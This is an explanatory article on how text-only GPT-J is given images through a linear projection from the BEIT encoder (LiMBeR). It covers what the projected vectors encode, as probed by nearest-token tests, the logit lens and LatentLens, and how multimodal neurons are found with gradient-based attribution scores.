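# Multimodal neurons in text-only transformers given projected image inputs

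## How a text-only language model is made to accept images

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Some language models trained only on text can describe photographs once a second network turns each photograph into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model's weights stay unchanged. In one such system, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, found single units that fire on particular image content, such as horses, and push the output towards words for it. They called these units multimodal neurons. Other researchers had already used the name for units inside CLIP, a network trained on images paired with their captions. The 2023 finding was more surprising because the language model had learned only from text and the image network only from images.

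### What happens inside GPT-J

The language model in these experiments is GPT-J, a transformer with about six billion weights that Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released in 2021. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. An embedding matrix then converts each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The rest of the network operates only on vectors, so it can process any sequence of vectors of the right size, whether or not they came from the embedding matrix. *MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason a language model can accept images.

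Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. GPT-J has 28 layers, according to its model card, *GPT-J 6B*, and every layer adds two things to the stream:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of that layer's attention, and m(ℓ) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. At each position, each of the 16 attention heads weights that position and all earlier ones, but no later ones, and adds a weighted mix of their contents. So if an image comes before its caption, a caption word can draw on the whole image, but the image vectors cannot draw on the caption.

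The MLP works on one position at a time:

m(ℓ) = W_out GELU(W_in h(ℓ−1))

W_in expands the 4,096 numbers of the stream to 16,384. GELU is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. W_out reduces the result to 4,096 numbers again. Each of the 16,384 numbers in the middle is one neuron, so the 28 layers have 458,752 neurons in total.

Each neuron has 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights, all set during training. The network takes the dot product of the input weights with the stream, which is large when the two point in roughly the same direction, and passes it through GELU to get the neuron's activation. It then multiplies the output weights by the activation and adds the result to the stream. A neuron "for" horses is one whose input weights tend to line up with the stream where horses appear in the input, and whose output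 weights make words about horses more likely.

In most transformers, attention acts first and the MLP takes the updated stream as its input, but in GPT-J the two run in parallel on the same input, as Eichenberg and colleagues note. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes a later model with the same layout, gives the layer as x + Attn(LN(x)) + FF(LN(x)), where FF is the MLP and LN is a normalising step that the equations above leave out. The motive for the parallel layout was speed, and it raised throughput by 15% in Wang's code. The layout also matters when tracing a signal, because whatever attention brings to a position in layer 8 can affect neurons only in layer 9 and beyond.

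The last layer is followed by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every vocabulary token. In the notation of *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, the score of token t is z_t = w_t · h, where w_t is the row for that token and h is the final vector at the last position. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A neuron can therefore influence the next word by adding a vector to the stream that points towards the rows of certain words, or by providing input to later layers that do.

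### LiMBeR, step by step

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) built the first relevant system, Frozen, in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They kept a seven-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained an image encoder from scratch by passing the captioning error backwards through the language model to the encoder. The encoder turned each image into two vectors, which preceded the caption like two extra words. When they trained the language model along with the encoder, accuracy on a standard set of questions about photographs fell from 29.5% to 24.0% with no worked examples, and from 38.2% to 29.2% with four. They attributed the drop to the small amount of captioned image data compared with the text the model had originally learned from.

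MAGMA, by Eichenberg and colleagues, followed the same year. It used GPT-J as the language model, started from CLIP's pretrained image encoder, and inserted adapters (small trained modules) between the frozen parts of GPT-J. Captions and answers improved. Both systems are awkward for studying neurons, because Frozen trained a whole encoder to suit the language model and MAGMA added trained modules inside the language model itself.

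Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, took almost all of that away. In their method, LiMBeR, both the image encoder and GPT-J stay frozen, and the only trained part is one linear layer between them. They tried several encoders. The one that Schwettmann and colleagues later chose for their search is BEIT, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of images and had no captions or labels to learn from. With BEIT a picture becomes a caption like this:

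1. The program resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a 14 by 14 grid of square patches, 196 in all.
2. BEIT turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. BEIT is itself a transformer, so the vector for one patch can also carry information about its surroundings.
3. The projection multiplies each of these vectors by one and the same matrix, which gives 196 vectors of 4,096 numbers. This sequence is the image prompt.
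4. The embeddings of the three tokens "A picture of" go on the end, so that GPT-J receives 199 vectors.
5. GPT-J processes them as it would any text and writes the caption one token at a time. For the neuron study it took the top-scoring token at every step.

The projection, which is the trained part, has 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million. That is roughly 0.07% of GPT-J's 6,053,381,344. Because the projection is linear, it can rotate, stretch or discard directions in BEIT's vectors, but it cannot respond to a combination of two features if it ignores each one alone. It also handles each patch separately, so it cannot compare one patch with another. Either kind of computation has to happen in BEIT or GPT-J.

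Merullo and colleagues trained the projection on CC3M, a collection of about three million images with captions from the web. At each step, GPT-J assigned a probability to every token of the true caption, given the image prompt and the caption so far. The error was propagated back through GPT-J's frozen layers to the projection, and only the projection changed. Training ran for 15,000 steps with 2,048 image-caption pairs in each, or about ten passes over the data. It took a little under two days on 16 graphics processors. The projection learns to produce whatever input makes GPT-J output the right words. The objective does not reward image vectors for resembling the embeddings of those words.

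MAGMA captions images much better when prompted with the words "A picture of". Eichenberg and colleagues measured the effect with CIDEr, a score for overlap with human captions that gives extra weight to informative words. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with human captions, the phrase raised the score from 7.5 to 57.1 with the same images and model weights. GPT-J evidently needs some text to get it to describe pictures.

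Merullo and colleagues warn that the model can also describe things that aren't in the image, a problem they call LM runoff. After producing "the beach", for example, it may add someone building a sandcastle because such sentences often continue that way, even if the picture has no sandcastle. Later words in a caption are therefore weaker evidence about the image than the first noun.

### How much depends on the image encoder

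Merullo and colleagues compared encoders whose training involved different amounts of language. CLIP learned to match images to full captions. NF-ResNet50 learned to sort images into named classes, which provides less linguistic supervision. BEIT was trained with neither captions nor class labels. They also trained projections from encoders with random weights and from a copy of BEIT further trained on classification. The table gives their scores on COCO captions and on visual question answering (VQA). CLIPScore uses a CLIP model to rate how well a caption fits its image, without reference to human captions.

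| Image encoder | Vectors per image | CIDEr-D | CLIPScore | VQA, no examples (%) | VQA, four examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 144 | 54.9 | 76.2 | 33.33 | 40.34 |
| BEIT, then classification | 196 | 51.0 | 74.2 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet50 | 2 | 36.2 | 68.9 | 27.63 | 39.17 |
| BEIT | 196 | 22.3 | 63.6 | 24.92 | 31.72 |
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | 2 | 4.8 | 49.5 | 25.34 | 37.43 |
| BEIT, random weights | 196 | 5.2 | 48.8 | – | – |
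| No image | 0 | – | – | 20.60 | 36.99 |

The random encoders are the baseline. Their projections received the same training on the same captions, but the output was still nearly worthless, so the projection cannot supply the content of the captions on its own and needs features that the encoder has already learned.

The trained encoders rank in order of their exposure to language, but they also differ in architecture, and Merullo and colleagues say they did not control the number of vectors per image. The two versions of BEIT are a better test because they share an architecture and a prompt length. Between them, the extra training on class labels raises CIDEr-D from 22.3 to 51.0.

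Freezing the image encoder and language model hurts performance surprisingly little. Merullo and colleagues trained their own version of MAGMA with the same CLIP encoder and GPT-J, but added adapters and trained the encoder too. It scored 47.5 on COCO, compared with 54.9 when they trained only the projection.

Schwettmann and colleagues write, citing Merullo and colleagues, that on COCO the BEIT version produces captions "on par with using CLIP as a visual encoder". But in the table BEIT's CIDEr-D is about two-fifths of CLIP's, and BEIT is behind CLIP on all ten captioning measures in the LiMBeR appendix. The remark may come from the caption of LiMBeR's own results table, where Merullo and colleagues describe BEIT as "on par with the other models" on CLIPScore. That description is also generous. On a scale from random BEIT to CLIP, BEIT gets a little over half of the way on CLIPScore and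 about a third of the way on CIDEr-D. (CLIPScore might favour captions that come from CLIP's own encoder, while CIDEr-D has no such tie.) This doesn't undermine the search for neurons, but the search took place in a system whose captions are often wrong about exactly what is in the picture.

### What BEIT gets across

Merullo and colleagues generated captions for some 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and counted how often the caption named the right animal. The rate was 59% with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet50, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with a random encoder. When BEIT's captions are wrong, they tend to name something related, such as another vehicle instead of a bus. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT passes on coarse visual properties about as well as the other encoders do, and lacks only the finer categories for which languages have separate words.

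Some of the evidence for that is stronger than the rest. One measure is Wu-Palmer similarity, which scores how close two words are in a taxonomy. Where captions named the wrong animal, the average was about 0.8 for all three trained encoders. This is weaker evidence, because any two animals are fairly close in a taxonomy of everything. The paper's appendix has a column headed "Random", presumably for an animal drawn at random, and its values mostly lie between 0.7 and 0.8. The result for ordinary COCO nouns is stronger evidence. The random level there is about 0.4, and BEIT does nearly as well as the other encoders, or better, in four of five groups of nouns.

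BEIT's overall question-answering score seems to understate what its vectors convey. With four worked examples, GPT-J scores 31.72% with BEIT and 36.99% with no image. The appendix gives results by question type. On "what sport is" questions, GPT-J scores 22% without an image, 36.6% with BEIT and 67.6% with CLIP, so BEIT's vectors carry some information the model can use. On "how many" questions, the score falls from 33.6% without an image to 18.8% with BEIT and 23.3% with CLIP, but it does not fall with NF-ResNet50, which supplies only two vectors per image. A long run of image vectors may disrupt the model's tendency to give common answers. The paper does not test this, but it would explain why a random encoder with two vectors beats BEIT.

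Merullo and colleagues tested whether the linear map, rather than BEIT, caused the loss by training simple classifiers directly on the encoders' vectors. BEIT's vectors generally held less fine-grained category information than the others, so much of the loss occurs before the projection.

They take the success of a linear map as a sign that language models and image models arrive at similarly structured concepts. A result in their appendix seems to conflict with this. Using representational similarity analysis, which measures whether items that are similar in one network's representations are also similar in another's, they found a very low correlation between GPT-J's representations of captions and any encoder's representations of the matching images. They suspect the measure is at fault, because it doesn't track how well the encoders perform in practice. Another explanation may be that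 a map with four million weights, trained on thirty million examples, can connect two spaces that are not especially alike.

### The same set-up in 2025 and 2026

In most current vision-language models, the language model is trained on images too, but researchers still sometimes keep it frozen, often because this makes its internal workings easier to study. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) followed LiMBeR's design, using a linear projection to connect a CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google. They kept Gemma's weights frozen so that they could use sparse autoencoders that others had already trained on the text model. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

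In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between encoders persists. They trained projections for nine pairings of three language models with three encoders, and had another model grade the captions from 1 to 10. Captions averaged 6.8 with CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained with text, and 4.4 with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Their projection was a three-layer MLP rather than a single linear layer, but the extra flexibility was not enough to make up for DINOv2's lack of language training.

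In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, through a projection with 50 million parameters. The combined model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, compared with 42.3% for the same model without the images. Unlike the BEIT experiment, this one used an encoder from a vision-language model, Kimi K2.6, but it shows that the basic method still works on a language model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-J.

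A good caption does not show where the image was translated into words. The projection might do it, giving GPT-J something close to a list of nouns, or GPT-J's layers might do it afterwards. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that it happens inside the transformer. Lee and colleagues, using a different method and a much larger model, think that the concepts arrive from the vision side and that the language model only puts them into its own vocabulary. It is also unclear whether the neurons play the same role for images as for text. Training the projection does not change GPT-J's weights, so in one sense every neuron was already there. But a neuron that promotes "horse" when the input is a picture of a horse may have already done so for text, or the projection may have learned to activate a neuron that previously did something else.

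## What the projected image vectors contain

In the simplest case, a projection would map each patch to a vector close to the embedding of a word for what the patch shows. For a photograph of a snowboarder, GPT-J would then receive something like "snow snow man snow board". Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the BEIT projection does this.

### The nearest-token test

They took 1,000 random COCO images and compared the projected vectors with the rows of GPT-J's embedding matrix, using cosine similarity:

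cos(x, e_t) = (x · e_t) / (‖x‖ ‖e_t‖)

Here x is a projected vector and e_t is the embedding of token t. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. The researchers used the five tokens with the highest values as the "translation" of the patch. As a baseline, they did the same with 1,000 random vectors of 4,096 numbers.

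The researchers scored the lists of tokens with CLIPScore and with BERTScore, which rates how well a text matches the captions people wrote for the image. BERTScore uses a language model called BERT to turn each token of both texts into a vector, and bases the score on how similar each token is to its closest match in the other text. A near-synonym therefore still gets partial credit.

| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
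|---|---|---|
| Five tokens nearest to a random vector | 19.22 | .3286 |
| Five tokens nearest to an image vector | 19.17 | .3291 |
| Five nouns from the human captions | 27.89 | .4470 |
| GPT-J's caption | 23.62 | .5251 |

The row of nouns shows that both metrics can recognise a list of five words that fits the picture. The tokens nearest to the image vectors do no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors. (These CLIPScores are on a different scale from those of Merullo and colleagues, who gave BEIT's captions 63.6. The original formula multiplies the similarity by 2.5, and the figures here seem to leave that out.)

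Schwettmann and colleagues also compared the full distributions of CLIPScores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic, D, is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of two samples. For image vectors against random vectors, D was .037 with p above .5, meaning that two samples from the same distribution would show a gap at least that large more than half the time. For image vectors against the human nouns, D was above .9. Even the best patch in each image did no better than the best random vector, which matters because most of a picture can be snow or sky, and an average over 196 patches could hide a few that decode well.

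One example is a photograph of a snowboarder, which GPT-J captioned "A person jumping on the ice." The five tokens nearest to one patch's projected vector were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Another patch gave "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged", and a third gave "oily", "stant", "cement", "Caribbean" and "Nad". A random vector gave "Movement", "Ord", "CLUD", "levy" and "LI". Across 35 patches of this image, the average BERTScore was .33 for both the projected image vectors and the random ones.

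"Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers" concludes that the projection produces vectors that fit into GPT-J's embedding space but do not yet correspond to language related to the image, and that the translation from image to language happens deeper inside the transformer.

### What the null result leaves open

The projected vectors must contain information about the picture, because GPT-J has no other access to it and its captions are far better than chance. It is not known what form this information takes, but the nearest-token test rules out a vector pointing towards the embedding of a fitting word.

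A token's embedding doesn't depend on context, so "bank" has the same embedding in sentences about rivers and money. As the layers add their outputs to the residual stream, the vector at that position comes to depend on the surrounding sentence. A projection could produce vectors that resemble those normally found in the stream several layers later, and training on captions would not penalise this. Soft prompts, which are input vectors optimised to make a text model do some task, can also work without being close to the embeddings of readable words.

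The image vectors also probably share a large common component, so the cosine may mostly reflect that component rather than what distinguishes one patch from another. In the snowboarder example, "+++" is among the nearest five tokens for six of the 35 patches and "GY" for four, while no token recurs between patches in the random list. With a vocabulary as large as GPT-J's, this repetition is very unlikely to be chance. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an average vector before comparing text with images for this reason. The 2023 test compared the vectors without subtracting an average.

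Still, later work on other models also found that projected vectors tend to be far from word embeddings. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that for most patches, the cosine between the image vector and its nearest word embedding is only about 0.1. For comparison, among 50,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest to any given vector will usually have a cosine with it of roughly 0.06 or 0.07.

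### Reading the vectors with the logit lens

Another way to turn a vector into words is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

z(ℓ) = W h(ℓ)

W is the unembedding matrix, and the vector at layer ℓ is read as the tokens with the highest scores in z(ℓ). At image positions, these readings typically improve with depth. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* reports that words at the output layer often fit the patch, even though the model isn't trained to predict a word at that position. It attributes this to the language model translating the image vectors as it processes them.

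*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that the logit lens, which reads vectors through the unembedding, cannot by itself separate meaning that was already there after the projection from meaning that the language model added. A concept could be in the vector from the start but become visible to the logit lens only after later layers have rotated it towards the output vocabulary.

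The logit lens is also biased towards the next token in a text, because a language model learns to predict that token at each position. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, the lens returned "potato" at an image patch showing the written word "couch". They also tried the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer to bring its reading closer to the final output. It helped slightly in one of four models and made the results worse in the other three.

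### LatentLens, step by step

LatentLens, their own method, compares an image vector with the vectors that the same language model computes for words inside phrases. It works as follows:

1. Run some three million short phrases through the language model. The phrases come from Visual Genome, where people described parts of photographs ("multiple cows standing in a field").
2. At eight layers, from the first to the last but one, store the residual-stream vectors of the words, with at most 20 different contexts for each vocabulary token.
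3. Run an image through the combined model and take the vector at one patch position, at any layer or at the input.
4. Compute its cosine similarity with all stored vectors, including those from other layers.
5. Return the five closest words, each with the phrase it came from.

For a patch on a church tower, the closest match was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

To measure how often such readings make sense, the researchers showed GPT-5 the image, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words without their phrases. GPT-5 counted the vector as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was conceptually related to it, or named something elsewhere in the image. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68, where 0 is chance level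 and 1 is perfect agreement.

Nine of their 15 models are the frozen pairings of OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B with CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. The other six are existing vision-language models. For each model, they sampled 100 patches from 100 images and judged them at several layers. The averages over models and layers were:

| Method | What it compares the image vector with | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
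| Nearest embedding | Static embeddings of tokens | 32% |
| Logit lens | Rows of the unembedding | 24% |
| LatentLens | Vectors of words in phrases, from eight layers | 68% |

In almost all of the nine frozen pairs, LatentLens found 60% to 85% of vectors interpretable at every layer, including the input. The existing models vary more, from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for the two models with around 30 billion parameters.

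Results for the nearest-embedding method, which is essentially the 2023 test with a different judge, depend heavily on the language model. With OLMo, 34% to 62% of vectors were interpretable by this method from the input onwards, compared with less than 20% with Qwen2. So the failure of static embeddings in GPT-J does not generalize to all projections. If Schwettmann and colleagues had used OLMo, they might have reported that the projection does part of the translation.

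### How far to trust the percentages

The judge's standard is lenient, since one related word out of five is enough and the relation can be loose. LatentLens also has an advantage over the other two methods because its words all come from descriptions of photographs, while a model's vocabulary is full of word fragments and punctuation.

Krojer and colleagues saved copies of one projection, between CLIP and OLMo, during training. With the same phrases and the same judge, only about 12% of vectors were interpretable after 100 steps, compared with 71% at the end. Most of the interpretability therefore comes from training the projection. But when they trained a projection to answer whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the picture, 38% of vectors still counted as interpretable. The words were generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside", and none of the nearest neighbours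 matched those of the captioning model. A reader may therefore learn little about the picture from a vector that counts as interpretable.

A three-layer network could in principle do some translating that a single matrix cannot, so the most relevant test for comparison with LiMBeR is replacing the network with a linear layer. In the CLIP and OLMo model, this lowered interpretability by only 0.2 percentage points from 72.3%. About two of the five nearest words stayed the same, compared with 2.5 when only the random seed changed. A linear map is thus enough to give interpretable vectors, at least with CLIP, which learned from captions.

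DINOv2 is closer to BEIT because it learned from images alone. Its vectors were at least as interpretable as those of the other encoders. With LLaMA3, 77.4% were interpretable on average, compared with 62.3% for SigLIP. The encoder therefore does not need exposure to language for its projected vectors to end up near the representations of fitting words. But the DINOv2 models wrote clearly worse captions than the SigLIP ones, so interpretability is not a good guide to how useful the vectors are to the language model. For example, a vector near "animal" counts as interpretable for an image of a zebra, but it would not let the model name the zebra.

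### Resemblance to the middle layers

Because LatentLens stores text vectors from several layers, it can also show which layer's text vectors an image vector most resembles. Image vectors at the input are mostly closest to text vectors from the middle of the network, often layers 8 to 16, rather than from the first layers. With SigLIP and OLMo, the majority of nearest neighbours for input vectors came from layer 8. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. They also found it in all six existing models, although in Qwen2-VL the leap went only to layer 4.

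They suggest that an image vector arrives in a state that a word reaches only after several layers of processing. This is plausible because an encoder's output for a patch already reflects the patches around it. It also fits with how little image vectors change across layers. By layer 4, a text token's vector often has a cosine similarity below 0.4 with its starting point, while image vectors often stay above 0.8 into the middle layers.

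The length of the image vectors could explain part of that stability, since they are often ten to a hundred times as long as text vectors in these models. Each layer normalises its input first, so the output it adds does not grow with the length of the vector it receives. Adding an output of ordinary length to a very long vector hardly changes that vector's direction. The image vectors might therefore keep their direction even if they were not in a finished state.

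In some models, the closest text vectors come from the same layer, no matter which layer the image vector is taken from. With SigLIP and Qwen2, they always come from layer 16. This may only mean that vectors from layer 16 tend to be close to other vectors in general. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few extreme dimensions dominated the cosines and found no systematic sign of it, but other properties of a layer could have a similar effect. The claim that the matching words usually fit the picture does not depend on which layer they come from.

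*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) provides only weak evidence against the leap, because the researchers trained the language model on images after building the projections. They built the projections without captions, by giving image vectors the same mean and the same spread along the main directions as a set of text vectors. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, matching the input embeddings gave an average of 52.5 over 16 benchmarks, while matching the text vectors after layer 4 gave 52.3 and after layer 8 gave 52.0. In the same comparison, a random projection scored 51.4 and a conventionally trained one 51.3, so the scores can hardly show which format suits a frozen model.

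### Two other ways to look at the vectors

Wybitul and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from words to images. They computed a vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at some layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google vision-language model, and centred it by subtracting the average vector of 100 other words. Then they adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its vector at that layer, also centred, pointed in the same direction. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which was not used in the optimisation, what the image showed. If text and images had nothing in common at that layer, the image should be a meaningless pattern.

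Given a hint about the category ("What animal is in the image?"), GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons at layer 1. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. It failed to recognise famous people and nationalities at every layer. Recognition also collapsed in Gemma's middle layers, but not in those of InternVL 3 8B, the only other model tested. A failure could be due to the optimisation rather than poor alignment, so the figures are a lower bound on the alignment.

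The method shows that some image can match the word's vector, but not that ordinary photographs do. Wybitul and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment with 100 photographs each of apples and oranges. In the early and late layers of Gemma, the vector for "apple" was more similar to the apple photographs than to the orange ones, and the reverse held for "orange". The nearest-token test did not find this kind of alignment in GPT-J. However, Gemma's training included images, so its early layers may have adapted to them, which GPT-J's could not. Venhoff and colleagues, who kept their language model frozen and used sparse autoencoders, found the alignment in the middle to late layers.

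Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, studied how much information the projected vectors carry, whether or not it looks like language. They fine-tuned only the projection of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with a CLIP encoder, on four specialised tasks, such as recognising plant diseases. Before and after this fine-tuning, they trained a separate small classifier to do the task directly from the projected vectors. The table gives F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy from 0 to 1.

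| Task | Separate classifier, before | Separate classifier, after | Whole model, before | Whole model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant diseases | .570 | .413 | .106 | .222 |
| Textures | .640 | .474 | .188 | .451 |
| Skin diseases | .311 | .218 | .066 | .293 |
| Disaster images | .750 | .603 | .517 | .623 |

The model improved on every task while its projected vectors became less informative to the classifier. Verma and colleagues infer that the language model, not the projection, identifies the relevant visual attributes, even when the language model is frozen.

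The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The language model did not change in this experiment, so the whole improvement must come from the new projection. Before the extra training, the vectors already held enough information to classify plant diseases at .570, but the model managed only .106. The training seems to have lost some of this information while putting the rest into a form the language model could use. The projection therefore performs a kind of translation, even if it does not recognise any diseases by itself. The experiment shows that a vector can contain a visual distinction that the language model cannot use.

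### What survives of the 2023 conclusion

Schwettmann and colleagues' narrow finding still stands that the BEIT projection does not give GPT-J a list of word embeddings, and that something in GPT-J's layers has to turn the vectors into scores for words. Their broader claim that image prompts "do not encode interpretable semantics" cannot be supported by a comparison with static embeddings, because the comparison would give the same null result if the vectors encoded meaning in the format of a middle layer.

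Their statement that translation happens inside the transformer could describe two different processes. GPT-J might receive visual features such as stripes, legs and grass, which its layers combine into a representation of a zebra. Multimodal neurons would then do the recognising. Or the vectors might already point in the direction that GPT-J's middle layers use for zebras, or at least for animals, so that the remaining layers only have to produce the word. In that case, multimodal neurons would do much the same work as when GPT-J processes text about zebras.

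The LatentLens results favour the second account for OLMo, Qwen2 and LLaMA3. They also make it more likely for GPT-J, because the vectors were still readable when the projection was linear and when the encoder had no language training. But Krojer and colleagues did not test GPT-J or BEIT, or combine a linear projection with DINOv2. Merullo and colleagues found that BEIT's vectors contain less detail about categories than CLIP's, so any concepts already present in the vectors GPT-J receives are probably coarse.

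Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether the resemblance affects what the model writes, and one of their results is a reason for caution. After 1,000 training steps, 67% of the vectors in the CLIP and OLMo model were interpretable at the input and the first layer, but only 17% were in the deeper layers. OLMo was frozen, so its weights were the same at the end of training, when the deeper layers reached 71%. LatentLens can therefore match vectors to fitting words even when the vectors are not in a form that the language model carries forward.

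Building a LatentLens index for GPT-J and applying it to the original BEIT projection would show whether its vectors also resemble words in context. Testing whether GPT-J uses that resemblance would require changing the vectors along the matching directions, for example from "horse" towards "cow", and checking whether the caption changes accordingly.

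## How the neurons are found

GPT-J's layers turn the projected image vectors into scores for words, and any of the model's 458,752 neurons could take part. To narrow the search, Schwettmann and colleagues gave each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how far the logit of a caption word would fall if the neuron's value were set to zero. The scores produce a shortlist, but they don't show what a neuron responds to or which words it promotes.

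### The attribution score

Let y be the logit of the target word, such as "horse", and let Z be the value of one neuron at one patch position. If everything before the neuron stays the same, y depends only on Z, and setting the neuron to zero changes the logit from y(Z) to y(0). Finding y(0) exactly takes a new run of the network, but the slope at the current value gives an estimate:

y(0) ≈ y(Z) − Z · ∂y/∂Z

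This treats the logit as a straight line between Z and zero. Rearranging gives the logit lost by removing the neuron, which is the attribution score g:

g = Z · ∂y/∂Z ≈ y(Z) − y(0)

Because a neuron adds its activation times its output weights to the stream, the slope is a dot product if Z is the activation:

∂y/∂Z = v · d

Here v is the neuron's list of output weights, and d is the gradient of y with respect to the stream at that patch, which measures how much y would change per unit change in each number of the stream.

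As a toy example, suppose the stream has two numbers instead of 4,096, the logit of "horse" is 8.0, and d is (0.4, −0.5).

| Neuron | Activation Z | Output weights v | Slope v · d | Score g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 6 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| D | 2 | (−0.5, 0.4) | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Removing neuron A should lower the logit to about 7.7. Neuron B fires twice as strongly as A, but it raises the logit through one number in the stream and lowers it equally through the other. Neuron C has a steep slope but hardly fires. Neuron D lowers the "horse" logit, so removing it should raise the logit to 8.8. Schwettmann and colleagues ranked neurons by the signed score, which puts neurons like D at the bottom.

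### One backward pass for 90 million scores

Each neuron has a value at each of the 196 patch positions, so one picture produces 89,915,392 values. Zeroing them one at a time would require a separate run of the network for each value, which would take more than 100 days at ten runs per second.

A single backward pass gives all the slopes. The forward pass has already stored every neuron's value. The backward pass starts at y and works back through the layers using the chain rule. At each layer, it multiplies the vector d already computed for each position by the layer's output weights, which gives the slopes of all 16,384 neurons at that position. It then uses the same d to compute the gradients for the layer below. Because the neurons share almost all of this work, the backward pass typically takes only about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

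### Why the target is the first noun

A backward pass has to start from a single number, so the researchers chose one word of each caption as the target. They used the first noun because it comes soon after the image prompt and depends less on words GPT-J has already written. In "A person jumping on the ice", the target is "person", whereas the choice of "ice" also depends on "jumping on the". If the noun has several tokens, the target is the first one.

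The target is the noun GPT-J wrote, whether or not it fits the picture, which makes sense if the aim is to explain the output. But captions based on BEIT usually fail to name the right animal, so for pictures of animals the search would mostly find neurons that contributed to a wrong word. A high score is therefore not evidence that a neuron recognises what is in the image.

### What the scores look like

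The supplement to the 2023 paper lists the 20 highest scores for each of seven COCO images. These are some of the entries for the image with the highest score:

| Neuron | Patch | Words it promotes most | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, unit 15772 | 119 | animals, embryos, kittens | 0.0214 |
| Layer 5, unit 4923 | 119 | birds, cages, species | 0.0145 |
| Layer 7, unit 12134 | 119 | aircraft, flight, airplanes | 0.0113 |
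| Layer 5, unit 4888 | 119 | Boat, sails, voy | 0.0085 |
| Layer 7, unit 14308 | 119 | uses, dec, bill | 0.0078 |
| Layer 10, unit 927 | 3 | onds, rog, lys | 0.0050 |

The words come from applying the unembedding to each neuron's output weights and play no part in the score.

Even the top score, 0.0214, is small. Lowering the target word's logit by that much would reduce the word's odds by about 2% if the other logits stayed the same. The 20 scores for this image total 0.155, and lowering the logit by that total would reduce the odds by about 14%, assuming the neurons' effects are additive. The choice of word seems to depend on many neurons that each contribute a little.

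Each entry is for one neuron at one patch, so the same neuron can appear repeatedly. In another image, unit 14504 of layer 8, which promotes "upstairs" and "homeowners", appears at five patches. Its highest score is 0.0071, but its five scores add up to 0.0234, more than the top entry in the table. Ranking by single patches can therefore understate neurons that respond across a large part of an image.

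Most of the entries can also come from a single patch. Patch 119 accounts for 15 of the 20 entries in the image above, and one patch accounts for 19 in an image whose neurons mostly promote words about vehicles. Neurons for animals, aircraft and boats all have high scores at patch 119, although no single noun fits all three. Some of these neurons may be responding to something the three share, such as a compact shape against a plain background, or may be promoting the target word indirectly through later layers.

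Unit 15864 of layer 9 is among the top 20 in five of the seven images, even though the images have little in common. The tokens it promotes include "lihood" and "Advertisements". The unit may rank highly so often because the score uses the logit rather than the probability. A neuron that raised the logits of all words equally would leave every probability unchanged but still get a high attribution score for any target. Subtracting the average logit of a set of competing words from y before taking the gradient would reduce this problem.

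### Where the estimate goes wrong

Schwettmann and colleagues call the score "a rough heuristic", and later work on similar estimates shows when it can fail. Researchers often use such estimates under the name attribution patching, which usually compares the current value with one from a different input rather than with zero.

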